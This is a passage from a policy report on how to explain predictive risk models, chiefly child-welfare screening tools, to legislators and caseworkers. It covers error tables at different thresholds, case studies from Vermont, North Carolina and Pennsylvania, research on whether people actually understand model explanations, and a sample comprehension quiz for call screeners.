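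He and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 group understood the factors least. They measured this by asking people which three factors had most influenced their own decision and comparing the answers with the SHAP ranking. This partly measures agreement with the model, since a person could understand the ranking perfectly and still prefer other criteria. The finding about abandoned answers does not have this weakness, although the researchers added the GPT-4 group later and had not included it in their registered plan.

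Results from loan decisions by people recruited online may not apply to child welfare screening, where workers have been quicker to dismiss a surprising score than to defer to it. Newer language models would also make fewer factual mistakes than GPT-4. But their greater fluency might make the main problem worse, because He and colleagues suspect that fluent, plausible answers persuade people to abandon their own. An agency that wants a chatbot could start with questions that have a definite answer in its records, such as which databases the score used and what the score was at the last referral, and leave the decision whether to investigate to the screener and her supervisor.

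## Explaining a model to legislators

A chatbot that can tell a screener which databases a score used is of little use to a legislator, who will never open the child's file. Legislators decide whether an agency may use a model, which outcome it should predict, at what score staff should act, which families its errors will harm, and how the state will find out whether it has worked. They can delegate some of these decisions to an agency, but they need to know that the decisions exist. An explanation of one child's score doesn't help with any of these decisions, because it doesn't show how many other children with high scores will never enter foster care.

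Some of these choices are awkward for politicians to make openly. The economist Diane Coyle points out in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that laws often pass because people with different aims can accept the same wording, whereas a model needs one precisely stated objective. Her example is the formula that set British school grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not announced this aim beforehand. The formula relied mostly on each school's past results, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that had usually done badly. It left out small classes, which spared many private schools. The government dropped the results after a few days of uproar. Explaining the formula clearly would have exposed the conflict between preventing inflation and treating each pupil fairly, but someone would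 still have had to choose between them.

Coyle adds that compromises work partly because people politely ignore such conflicts, so forcing them into the open has a downside. But legislators cannot preserve the compromise by staying silent about a screening model, because the software must have a threshold. If they do not discuss it, whoever configures the software will decide how many families the agency investigates for each child it finds.

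### One model, two thresholds

Suppose a state receives 10,000 referrals a year, and 1,000 of them end with the child's placement in foster care within two years, a base rate of 10 percent. A model ranks the referrals by risk, and the legislature can have the agency flag either the top 2,000 or the top 500 for investigation. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Flag 2,000 | Flag 500 |
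|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the child later enters foster care | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, but the child does not | 1,500 | 300 |
| Not flagged, but the child later enters foster care | 500 | 800 |
| Not flagged, and the child does not | 7,500 | 8,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Both columns use the same formula. The longer list includes half of the children who later enter foster care, and the shorter one includes a fifth. But three in four flags on the longer list are false positives, compared with three in five on the shorter one.

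A lobbyist could describe these results in very different ways without lying. The model is 80 percent accurate with the longer list, because it is right about 8,000 of the 10,000 referrals (500 it flagged and 7,500 it did not), and 89 percent accurate with the shorter one. A model that flagged nobody would be 90 percent accurate, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. The longer list's 1,500 false positives are 17 percent of the 9,000 referrals that did not end in foster care, and 75 percent of the 2,000 flags. Statisticians call the first figure the false positive rate, but a legislator who hears "a false positive rate of 17 percent" could easily think that 83 percent of flags are correct, when only 25 percent are.

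The more useful comparison is what the state gains by moving from the shorter list to the longer one. It would flag 1,500 more referrals, find 300 more children and add 1,200 false positives, or four for every extra child. Let *B* be the value of finding one child who would otherwise go unnoticed until she entered foster care, and *C* the cost of flagging one family wrongly. The longer list is better only if:

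300 × *B* > 1,200 × *C*, or *B* > 4 × *C*

The shorter list is better than no list if 200 × *B* > 300 × *C*, or *B* > 1.5 × *C*. A legislator who thinks that finding one such child justifies two or three wrong flags should choose the shorter list, and one who thinks it justifies ten should choose the longer. Analysts cannot work out *B* and *C* from the records. *B* depends partly on what happens after the flag, since finding a child early is worth much more if the agency can offer the family real help than if it can only open a file.

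Longer lists also need more staff. Letecia Loadholt, interim director of social services in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, told state legislators in June 2026 that her investigators averaged 17 cases each and should ideally have no more than eight, according to States Newsroom's *NC lawmakers hammer state, county officials following ‘horrific’ abuse death of six-year-old* (2026). If an investigator handles eight cases at a time and each takes 60 days, the limit in Allegheny, she can finish about 48 a year. The 1,500 extra flags would then require about 31 more investigators, or fewer if staff would have investigated many of those families anyway. If a state lengthens the list without hiring them, investigators will have less time for each family.

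The totals also don't show which families are wrongly flagged. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 referrals and 900 of the 1,500 false positives involve families on public benefits. These families would account for 30 percent of referrals but 60 percent of false positives. Legislators can see this only if the agency gives them the same table for each group.

### Putting the table in front of lay readers

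In experiments, most of the medical and psychology students who had to work out how often a positive test was correct got it wrong, even when they were given counts. Legislators may have the same difficulty, so a briefing should print the 25 and 40 percent figures beside the table. Both columns should also add up to the same total, here 10,000, so that readers can compare them directly.

Specialists call this kind of table a "confusion matrix", but legislators would probably find it easier to read if the row labels described what happened to the children. There is also good reason to leave overall accuracy off the page, since it led the police managers to mistake their crash model for a nearly perfect one.

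In sentences, the table might become:

> About 1,000 of every 10,000 reports end with a child in foster care within two years. If we investigate the 2,000 reports with the highest scores, we will reach 500 of those 1,000 children and miss 500. The other 1,500 investigations will involve children who would not have entered foster care. If we investigate only the top 500 reports, we will reach 200 of the children and miss 800, and 300 investigations will involve children who would not have entered foster care.

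The experiments behind this advice mostly asked people to read or calculate a single probability. But choosing a threshold means weighing two kinds of error, and a committee that reads every number correctly might still give more weight to whichever error comes first on the page. Reporting both errors in the same paragraph is a sensible precaution, though it may not be enough.

### A primer in Vermont

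The main laws on explaining models do not require anyone to brief legislators, so committees depend heavily on what witnesses choose to send them. On 4 May 2021 Vermont's House Judiciary Committee received a primer on risk assessment instruments for "legal decision-makers". The file list on the Vermont General Assembly's *House Committee on Judiciary* page shows that David D'Amora filed the primer and nine other documents over two days. The list shows who filed each document, who may not be its author.

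D'Amora was a senior policy advisor at the Council of State Governments Justice Center, which was helping Vermont reduce its prison population with funding from the US Justice Department and the Pew charity. In his slides, *Vermont Justice Reinvestment II Working Group Meeting* (D'Amora, 2020), he counted it as a strength that the state's corrections department steered higher-risk people into evidence-based programmes, which requires some way to estimate risk. He therefore had an interest in a reform that relies on risk assessment, though not in selling a particular tool.

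The committee had already handled a bill on pretrial risk assessments when the primer arrived. The governor had signed that bill five days earlier, on 29 April, according to the page for Vermont General Assembly's *H.20 (Act 14)* (2021). D'Amora filed the primer under another bill, S.7, where most of the papers concerned the expungement of criminal records. Members were deciding when to erase an old conviction rather than whether to adopt a risk tool.

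The four things to look for in a briefing would have meant something different for that decision. The outcome would be a new offence by someone whose record the state had erased. The base rate would be the share of such people who offend again, and the threshold would be the number of years they have to wait. The two errors would be erasing a record too early and refusing to erase one that no longer matters. Some of D'Amora's other papers, on stale criminal records and on how risk falls with time spent free of offending, had titles much closer to this question. A general primer can teach a legislator to ask for a base rate and error rates, but the figures have to come from Vermont's own records and be calculated for a particular rule.

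The committee's page also has a notice that the committee is not responsible for the accuracy of what it posts and that posting does not mean approval. Legislators and reporters who find a briefing on an official website could easily assume that someone there has checked it.

### A question-and-answer sheet in North Carolina

North Carolina's legislators had a predictive model to consider. In December 2025, six-year-old Dominique Moody died in Charlotte after what investigators describe as years of abuse and starvation. People had reported abuse or neglect 13 times, and a supervisor had overruled a caseworker who wanted to remove her from the home. In June 2026, the House Oversight Committee questioned officials for eight hours and heard from Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped develop Allegheny's tool and now works at the University of North Carolina. According to States Newsroom, she told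 members that the most common failure behind serious injuries and deaths is that agencies understand only in retrospect which information was critical.

The House then took up the North Carolina General Assembly's *Dominique Moody Act* (2026), Senate Bill 280. The UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 280 (2025-2026)* lists a pilot programme for predictive risk modelling among the parts legislators added.

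The legislature's website also has *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, a sheet of twelve questions and answers that lists no author and cites no studies. Another website carries the same text under the name of the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), a think tank that has also published a paper urging states to adopt these models. The sheet probably came from FREOPP, but a legislator who read it on the legislature's website would see no sign that it came from an advocate.

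| What a legislator needs | What the sheet offers |
|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | It "depends on the problem a state is trying to solve", with future maltreatment, repeat reports and foster care entry as examples |
| Base rate | None, though the outcome should be common enough to measure reliably |
| Threshold | None |
| Error rates | None |
| Who bears the errors | Advice to leave out race and geography and to test the model on different groups |
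| Evidence | "Early implementations" have reported fewer injuries, deaths, repeat reports and disparities, with no places, numbers or studies |

Leaving open which outcome a model will predict is defensible before a state has built anything, and the sheet rightly advises checking a model against serious injuries and deaths. But the choice between repeat reports and foster care entry is one of the main decisions a legislature might want to make or at least review. A legislator who voted for the pilot based on this answer would not know what she had authorised the state to predict.

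None of the twelve questions is about how often a model is wrong. That omission is harder to defend, because error rates from Allegheny were available and would have given members a rough idea, even though North Carolina's would differ. The sheet also describes a model as "a decision-support tool, not a decision-maker". A legislator would want to know which kind of tool she was voting for, but that description fits both Allegheny's, where a high score makes investigation the default, and Douglas County's, where no score triggers anything.

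The think tank's paper gives a little more specific evidence. FREOPP reports that Allegheny's tool "has been associated with" a 23 percent reduction in child deaths and near-deaths, but gives neither the number of children nor the comparison behind the figure. Both matter because these events are rare. In a county with 20 of them in a typical year, a 23 percent fall would mean four or five fewer, and chance alone would often move the total by that much. FREOPP also cites a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, which it acknowledges has not yet been published.

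It is uncertain whether a model would have helped Dominique. According to Carolina Journal's *NC budget funds key Dominique Moody reforms*, a state review found that the county had screened out five reports about her household, four of which it should have investigated, and that workers had not adequately reviewed the household's history. A score built from past reports might have prompted them to look again. But a wider review of 58 of the county's cases found that in 52 percent of them, intake workers had not asked enough questions about the alleged maltreatment. A model cannot use information that nobody recorded. The sheet's response to the suggestion of hiring more caseworkers is that even the best-trained professionals can act only on the information they have. That is true, but investigators with twice the ideal caseload also have less time to gather information.

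Among the opponents, NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that wants agencies to remove fewer children, warned that escalating more cases would tear families apart and overload workers. It proposed a "de-escalation team" to re-examine whether each foster child needs to be in care and whether typical cases are really about poverty. Supporters were worried about one row of the error table, the children whom a county does not flag, and opponents about another, the families whom it flags wrongly. Estimates of both would have shown members how many families each side was talking about, though they would not have ended the argument.

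The House passed the bill unanimously in June, but the budget that the governor signed on 7 July left out the modelling pilot. Representative Allen Chesser, one of the bill's leading sponsors, told Carolina Journal that legislators had run out of time and had not turned against it. The budget did pay for six state employees to review cases in "high-risk homes".

The House bill's definition of a high-risk home is itself a set of thresholds. It includes, for example, any household with two or more screened-out reports that indicate a pattern of concern, and families with five or more neglect cases, or three or more if any of them involved abuse. Anyone can understand these criteria without knowing statistics, but the criteria don't show how many households will qualify each year, how many children in those households will come to harm, or how many children who come to harm live in homes that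 don't qualify. Legislators therefore need the same table for a rule they write themselves as for a model.

### The sentencing tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's Sentencing Commission to develop a risk assessment tool for sentencing. The work took almost a decade, and judges then ignored the tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) traces this history through public records and interviews with 15 criminal court judges, probation officers, and current and former Commission staff.

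The tool was meant to help judges identify people who might suit an alternative to the usual sentence. Its formula is simple enough to work out by hand. A defendant gets points for age, gender, past convictions, the type of offence and any juvenile record. Age, for instance, adds five points for someone under 21 and none for someone over 49. The total runs from 0 to 18, and the Commission divided that range into low, typical and high risk.

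Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies, overwhelmingly against the tool. They came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the research institute AI Now, prominent academics and local community groups. Many argued that a formula based on criminal records would perpetuate racial bias. Probation officers objected that the tool would add to the workload of already overworked departments. Commission staff told Pruss that the 2010 law required them to go ahead regardless, so they removed the most controversial parts one at a time and asked for comments after each change.

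In one change, the Commission switched the predicted outcome from rearrest to a new conviction within three years of release from prison. Witnesses had objected that arrests are a poor measure of crime and partly reflect racial profiling. The switch was a better response than a warning label because it altered what the model was built to predict. It did not remove the problem, since a conviction usually starts with an arrest. It also changed the meaning of every error rate. For example, a high score for someone who is later arrested but not convicted was a correct prediction under the old definition and is a false positive under the new one.

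Error rates did influence the Commission at one point. In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool at the Commission's request. They recommended dropping the high-risk category because of its low accuracy, removing gender from the formula, raising the cut-off for high risk, and abandoning a separate scale for violent crime that produced too many false positives. The Commission adopted the last two recommendations. An error table makes this kind of decision possible, but here the specialist agency made it, nine years after the legislature had voted for a tool.

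The most drastic change was to what judges would see. An earlier version showed the defendant's score and where it fell among other people's scores. The final version, which courts began using in July 2020, shows a small text box. It reads "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report, a background document that might persuade the judge to consider a different sentence.

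The same two words therefore describe people at both ends of the scale, so a judge who notices them cannot tell whether the defendant is among the least or the most likely to be convicted again. One judge pointed out that people know the box comes from a risk tool and may take it as a sign of danger, which would be wrong for a low-risk defendant. Following the suggestion could also hurt such a defendant, because a presentence report can take 60 days or more, and someone facing a minor sentence might spend that time in jail.

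There was little danger of either in practice, because only two of the 15 judges consulted the tool regularly. Those two could not remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". The judges already had settled habits. Some ordered reports for every trial case, some only for serious ones, and others almost never. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful, because in many counties they contain little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant.

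Many also did not know what the tool was. All but two had some misconception about it, such as thinking that it showed them a score. One wondered whether the information would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert". Another did not believe that the county had such a tool and rang a supervising judge during the interview to check. The Commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

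Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain this. A small majority of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and four were enthusiastic advocates. More than half wanted information that was missing from the box, such as how different sentences affect reoffending, how the tool reached its result ("Show me the math"), or simply the words "high", "moderate" or "low". The Commission had removed some of this information from the screen in response to its critics.

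Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part, which is a small sample. But those who agreed were probably more interested in the tool than their colleagues, which makes the fact that they didn't use it more significant. Pruss discloses that she has been involved in campaigns against such technology, but the Commission's own figures support her main finding, because judges ordered presentence reports no more often after the tool was introduced.

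Opponents and legislators had reason to judge the effect of public testimony differently. Hannah Sassaman, a community organiser who had opposed the tool, told reporters that the final version would be "considerably less damaging" than the original, and by that standard the campaign succeeded. From the legislature's side, the state had spent years and public money on a tool that met the wording of the 2010 mandate but did not affect sentencing.

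Much of the argument had been about bias and accuracy, and less about what a judge would do differently. Even the audit's projections assumed that every judge would follow the tool. An error table makes the same assumption unless someone corrects it. In the invented state with 10,000 referrals, flagging 2,000 finds 500 children only if staff investigate every flag. If they investigated one flag in ten, they would find about 50. Legislators should ask how often staff are likely to follow a flag, and what evidence supports the agency's answer.

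### What other officials can and cannot stand in for

Few, if any, controlled studies of explanations have tested legislators. The experiments on risk formats tested mostly patients, students and other lay readers, and the studies of explanations for single cases tested call screeners and judges. Pruss interviewed people affected by a legislature's decision but did not interview the legislators who voted for it.

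Part of the reason may be that there are few legislators to test. North Carolina's House has 120 members. If half received a sheet like the one on the legislature's website and half received an error table, a difference between 50 and 60 percent correct answers could easily be due to chance. A convincing experiment would need several legislatures, and their busy members would have to agree to take a test.

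Interviews with people near policymakers are easier to arrange. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 developers, managers and advisors who worked on algorithms for Dutch public bodies, nearly all of them in social security. They found that policymakers often lacked the technical skill to interpret a system's limits and uncertainty, and relied on developers to make decisions about fairness. Developers ended up advising on policy, sometimes without the necessary knowledge of the field. One participant had the opposite complaint, that it was hard to get a focused answer about how anyone would use the model.

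These are mostly accounts of policymakers by people who work with them, and a developer may underestimate what a minister understands. Still, the pattern fits North Carolina, where the expert who told the committee about such tools also developed them. Her knowledge was a good reason to invite her, but a committee would depend less on her view of which numbers matter if it also asked its own research staff, or a statistician with no stake in the result, to fill in the error table.

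Findings from other groups about how people read numbers probably apply to legislators, at least roughly. There is no obvious reason why a legislator without statistical training would find "1 in X" less confusing than a patient does, or would be better at working out how many flags are correct.

Findings about how officials use explanations apply less well to legislators. Counterfactual explanations failed with judges, who asked why they should change a decision over something that had not happened, but those judges were deciding about one defendant. Legislators consider hypothetical cases all the time because their rules have to cover future cases. A statement such as "if the threshold were 19 instead of 18, the county would flag fewer families and miss more children" might therefore suit them well.

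The study closest to a legislator's task is probably the one in which people without technical training decided whether an institution should adopt a prediction system. Participants who saw a serious risk asked why anyone would introduce the system, while the others asked how it worked, and legislators may well divide the same way. But those participants answered only for themselves. A legislator votes in public, often with a party position and an adviser's summary, and may have to defend the vote to the parents of a child the model missed or to a family it wrongly flagged. She may also first encounter the subject at a hearing about a child's death, where the harm of missing a child is obvious to everyone and the additional families a lower threshold would flag are not present.

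## Testing whether people have understood

A legislator can find a briefing clear and still wrongly think that a false positive rate of 17 percent means 83 percent of flags are correct. Detecting this mistake requires asking her how many flags are correct and checking her answer. Many evaluators instead ask people whether they understood an explanation, which is quicker but measures only whether they think they did.

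### Comprehension, confidence, satisfaction and trust

Comprehension is what a person can correctly state or predict about a model. Confidence is how well she feels she understands it, satisfaction is whether she found the explanation useful, and trust is her willingness to rely on the model.

| | How researchers usually measure it | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | A quiz with right and wrong answers | Lucky guesses and general knowledge |
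| Confidence | Agreement with a statement such as "I understand the algorithm", often from 1 to 7 | Familiarity with charts and statistics |
| Satisfaction | Questions about which parts of a screen helped | A format that people are used to |
| Trust | Questions about relying on the model | Results that match the person's own opinion |

Colorado's screeners said that factor contributions had helped them, which shows that they were satisfied but not whether they could have explained what a contribution was.

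### Four kinds of question

A common test of comprehension is to show someone a case and ask what score the model will give it, or which of two cases will score higher. Some answers will be right by luck. If a question has *m* options and people who do not know the answer pick at random, then:

share who knew = (share correct − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

If 55 percent of staff choose the right answer from four options, and those who didn't know it guessed at random, then about (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 40 percent knew it. The true share is higher if a common misconception leads the others to the same wrong answer, because fewer of them will then guess correctly.

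A tester can also ask how the score would change if one factor were different. General knowledge is a bigger problem here than luck, since anyone can guess that more past reports raise a child's score. To prevent such guesses in an experiment on university admissions, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, 2019) hid the names of some attributes and asked, for instance, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. This worked as a test, but some participants said they could not fully trust an algorithm with unnamed variables. An agency would do better to ask about a real factor with a surprising effect. In Allegheny's model, for example, records of neurotic disorders slightly lowered the score, which few people would guess.

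A test of whether people understand a risk score needs a question about which event the score predicts. This question takes seconds to ask and is easy to forget. The admissions experiment did not need it, because the algorithm's output was the decision.

The hardest test is to include an error and see who notices. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) examined whether explanations help people recognise the limits of a system that answers questions about pictures. It manipulated some of the system's input and compared how people judged the answers with and without explanations. Participants struggled to use the explanations to work out what the system could do, even in a simple case. A similar test in child protection might show a referral that includes the wrong father, or a list of reasons that misstates whether one of them raised or lowered the prediction.

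### Adjustable inputs and visible weights

Cheng and colleagues recruited 202 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded three who failed an attention check. Most participants had little or no knowledge of algorithms. The algorithm used a weighted sum of a student's attributes, such as test scores, to place each applicant in one of four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

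The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Each of the other four groups used a different interface, which either showed fixed student profiles or let people change the values, and either hid the weights or displayed them as a bar chart. Everyone then took a 12-question quiz, with a bonus for correct answers.

| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Minutes spent |
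|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles, weights hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles, weights shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable values, weights hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable values, weights shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that adjustable values added about two correct answers and visible weights about one. Simple averages of the four interfaces in the table give smaller gains, of 1.6 and 0.7. People with adjustable values also spent longer, which may explain some of their advantage. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

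Seeing the weights improved people's answers but did not make them feel they understood more, perhaps because the chart showed how complicated the algorithm was. People with more technical experience rated their own understanding higher and trusted the algorithm more, but did no better on the quiz.

Trust hardly differed between the groups. Several participants objected to a machine making such a decision at all, and a better explanation gave them no reason to change their minds. An agency that surveys its staff about trust will therefore learn little about what they understand.

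### Right predictions from wrong theories

A person can also predict a model well without knowing how it works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, proposed that prediction depends on three conditions:

- The idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind ("available").
- It forms a single idea, not a mixture of unrelated ones ("compact").
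- The person and the algorithm apply it in the same way ("aligned").

To test this, one study showed 1,250 people political posts from Twitter/X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without describing the algorithm to them. Participants studied a ranked feed, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

When an algorithm met all three conditions, people predicted its output correctly 85 percent of the time. Otherwise they were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The least predictable algorithm that met the conditions scored 79.6 percent, and the most predictable one that did not scored 61.6 percent. People could do well even when the computation was very complex, as with an algorithm that used a large language model to rate writing quality. They did badly with one that counted commas, because hardly anyone thinks of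 commas.

Allegheny's score probably fails the second condition. The phrase "a long history with the agency" covers much of what the model uses, but not the number of children or the type of allegation. Even an explanation that brings an unfamiliar factor to mind cannot reduce 126 factors to one idea. A screener who has read a good manual may still be unable to predict many scores, so a test should not require accurate predictions.

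Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm accurately or almost accurately. Yet 8 percent of participants got at least 80 percent of their predictions right with a theory that had little or nothing in common with the algorithm. Some people whose feed ranked posts only by likes thought that retweets and views counted too. They did well because popular posts tend to have plenty of all three.

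Allegheny's workers often guessed scores accurately with theories that were only partly right. A wrong theory does harm in the unusual cases where it leads workers to expect a different score from the model's, so a test should include those cases. For example, two families might have identical records except that one receives food aid. Workers who think that any contact with public services raises the score will expect a higher one for that family, although the model stopped using welfare records in 2018. The tester should also ask workers why they made each prediction.

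### Asking people to explain in their own words

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, relied on such reasons instead of a quiz. They interviewed 30 people about an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had developed to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. The agency tried it briefly in 2018 and never put it into regular use. Everyone saw the same flow chart. Ten people also read text, ten heard the researcher explain it, and ten clicked through an interactive version.

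Participants then had to explain how the algorithm would handle a new case, and why it had placed two similar job-seekers in different groups. One job-seeker was a woman who cared for relatives or children, and the other was a man who did not. Explaining the different placements requires having learned which factors the algorithm uses.

The researchers analysed the answers with a framework from education that divides understanding into six abilities: explaining, interpreting, applying, taking a critical perspective, empathising, and reflecting on oneself. Nobody showed all six, though some combined up to four in one answer. Those who had read the text struggled most. One said it was easier when somebody explained things: "Then I can also ask until I get it." Participants in every group had trouble remembering the explanation because they could not look back at it.

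People who heard the explanation showed more empathy and self-reflection, but the format may have had little to do with this. Job-seekers tended to respond with empathy when asked whether the agency should use the algorithm to score people looking for work, and at least three of the five job-seekers were in the group that heard the explanation. Such imbalances are hard to avoid with only ten people per format. The study is better evidence for its method than for any format. For example, a car mechanic who had struggled with the text called one of the algorithm's decisions fair "because I was of the same opinion", and a rating scale would have recorded only that he approved.

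### Whether people understand fairness measures

Legislators often hear that a model is "fair", which can mean several incompatible things. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, used hiring examples to test whether non-experts understood three definitions. Demographic parity requires an employer to make offers to the same share of male and female applicants. Equal opportunity requires men and women to face equal rates of one kind of error, either rejecting qualified applicants or making offers to unqualified ones. Equalized odds requires equal rates of both errors.

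In a first survey, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity and got an average of 6.2 right. In a second, 349 people each saw one of the definitions and scored 53 percent on average. The definition about qualified applicants whom the employer rejected was the hardest. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school.

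The difficult version matters in child protection, where it would mean missing the same share of Black children as of white children among those who later enter foster care. It is uncertain how much harder this version is. In the second survey, the nine questions did not measure one consistent ability, so the researchers dropped the worst ones, leaving only four for this version and seven or eight for the others.

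Some wrong answers came from people who were not trying to apply the rule. In the first survey, those who said they had used only the rule averaged 7.1 correct answers, compared with 4.9 for those who had used their own ideas of what was right. A test for screeners should therefore include "What will the tool show?" and "What would you do?" as separate questions.

People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. The link was weak in the second survey, but it is a reason not to take a lack of objections at a hearing as a sign that members have understood.

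Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard that shows how an algorithm for matching people to vacancies treats different groups. It displays four fairness measures and a single score that combines them. The researchers tested it on 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job-seekers, using invented data with known biases against groups including women and older people.

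Participants took the same test before and after using the dashboard. Nearly half the marks were for explaining things in their own words. The median score rose from 39.6 to 43.2 percent. HR employees did no better than job-seekers. How well people felt they understood the dashboard was weakly related to their scores (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match). It was more closely related to how familiar they had felt with fairness measures beforehand (0.51).

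Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most on an attribute they chose. The time they spent on the task predicted who would succeed, but their test scores did not. The dashboard displays which groups have the worst results, so people could find the answer without knowing what the measures meant. A legislator could likewise find the most disadvantaged group on a chart of error rates and still be unable to say whether a proposed change would help.

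The type of question also affected who seemed to understand. Before using the dashboard, 40 people chose the right meaning of an "impact ratio" of 0.75, which is that one group gets suggestions at 75 percent of the rate of the most favoured group. Sixteen of them scored zero when asked to explain the term, even though they could still see the multiple-choice options. Of the 30 who had not chosen the right option, 11 explained the term well enough for full marks. Perhaps they knew what the measure compares but got the arithmetic wrong. An agency that uses only one kind of question will misjudge some of its staff.

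### Why people overrate their understanding

One cause is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate how well they understand a bicycle or a rainbow, and lower their estimate when asked to explain how it works. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the same effect with SHAP values. They showed 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers a table of 16 loan requests, shaded to show how much each factor had contributed to the predicted risk of default. Participants rated their understanding lower after being tested on it.

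Lists of factor contributions may be especially likely to make people overestimate their understanding. Someone who can name the factors and has seen their effects in a few cases may feel that they know how the model treats every case. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people who saw such lists wrongly thought they knew enough to change a factor and get the result they wanted. Those who saw how the algorithm worked as a whole did better when tested.

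Some people feel they understand a prediction system before anyone has explained it. In a study by Schmude and colleagues, 24 people questioned a researcher about such a system, and only four had said beforehand that they did not understand it well.

An agency that wants to know how confident its staff are should ask them after the quiz. It should focus most on people who are sure of a wrong answer, because they are the least likely to look anything up or ask a colleague.

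### From online volunteers to caseworkers

Most of these participants were not practitioners, and the few comparisons with practitioners are small. In the dashboard experiment, HR employees and job-seekers had similar scores, but with 35 people in each group, the researchers would probably have missed a difference of less than about 15 percentage points. The Austrian interviews included only five employment service workers, who showed no clear advantage over the other participants.

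Experience may even hinder understanding. A caseworker has strong and often justified beliefs about what puts a child in danger, so she is more likely than an online worker to answer from those beliefs instead of from the explanation. She also has less time to learn. The best group in the admissions experiment took 12 minutes to learn about one algorithm, while teams in Douglas County spent about that long on an entire referral.

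What people learn in a session may not last either. Judges who had correctly explained counterfactuals misread them in actual cases minutes later. Allegheny's workers still had misconceptions after about five years of daily use. An agency should test staff on the screen they normally use, and again some months after training.

The gap between how well people think they understand and how well they do when tested has appeared with loans, hiring and fairness measures, so caseworkers and legislators probably show it too. The format that worked best for admissions is much less certain to work best in a hotline office. Cheng and colleagues suggested repeating their experiment with judges and with people who have criminal records.

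### A sample test for a screening office

These questions are for call screeners who use a tool like Allegheny's, under the rules the county described in April 2024. Each multiple-choice question should also have an "I don't know" option. Managers will learn more from counting how many people chose each wrong answer than from total scores, because each wrong answer needs a different correction.

1. *The screen shows "high-risk protocol". Which event does the model predict?*
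   - **A court orders a child's removal from home within two years, if the county investigates.** Correct.
   - A child suffers a serious injury within two years. This confuses the proxy with the harm it stands in for.
   - A child comes to harm in the next few days. This mistakes a long-term estimate for a warning of immediate danger.
   - Someone reports the family again. The tool's first version had a separate model for this, which the developers dropped.

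2. *Of every 100 investigated referrals with this label, about how many end in a removal within two years?*
   - About 20. This is the rate for all investigated referrals, with or without the label.
   - **About 50.** Correct. The figure was 48 in the developers' test.
   - About 90. This takes "high risk" to mean "almost certain".

3. *Two households each have a toddler. The screen shows 8 for one and 16 for the other. What do you know?*
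   - **The second ranks higher, but the scores do not show how much greater the risk is.** Correct.
   - Removal is twice as likely in the second. This treats a rank as an amount.
   - The first has a 40 percent chance of a removal. This reads 8 out of 20 as a probability.
   - Every child in the second household scored 16. This overlooks that the screen shows only the highest score.

4. *The screen shows 13 for an eight-year-old boy. You add his sister, whose own score is 16. What will it show now?*
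   - 13. This assumes that the score belongs to the child the caller named.
   - 14 or 15. This assumes that the software averages the children's scores.
   - **16.** Correct.

5. *A caller reports a parent's drug use. You select that allegation, run the tool and get 17. Should you treat the risk as higher than 17 because of the drug use?*
   - Yes, because the tool considers only the family's history. This counts the allegation twice.
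   - **Not for the type of allegation alone, but the details may matter.** Correct. The model uses only broad categories.
   - No, because the tool has considered everything the caller said. This would ignore, for example, that the parent was driving with the child in the car.

6. *A clerk deletes two duplicate reports from a family's file, and the score falls. What has changed for the child?*
   - **Nothing at home. The estimate now uses more accurate records.** Correct.
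   - She is safer than before. This treats a factor in the model as a cause of harm.
   - Nothing, and the change shows that the scores are arbitrary. This overlooks that scores change when the records do.

7. *A family moved here last month. Doctors in their old county treated their five-year-old for severe behavioural problems. The score is 3. What should you suspect?*
   - Nothing, because the model must have found the treatment unimportant. This assumes that the model has every record.
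   - **The tool may have no record of the treatment, so the score may be too low.** Correct.
   - The software has broken down. This mistakes missing data for a technical fault, and could lead someone to ignore later scores that are sound.

8. *In two sentences, explain to a new colleague what "high-risk protocol" means.*
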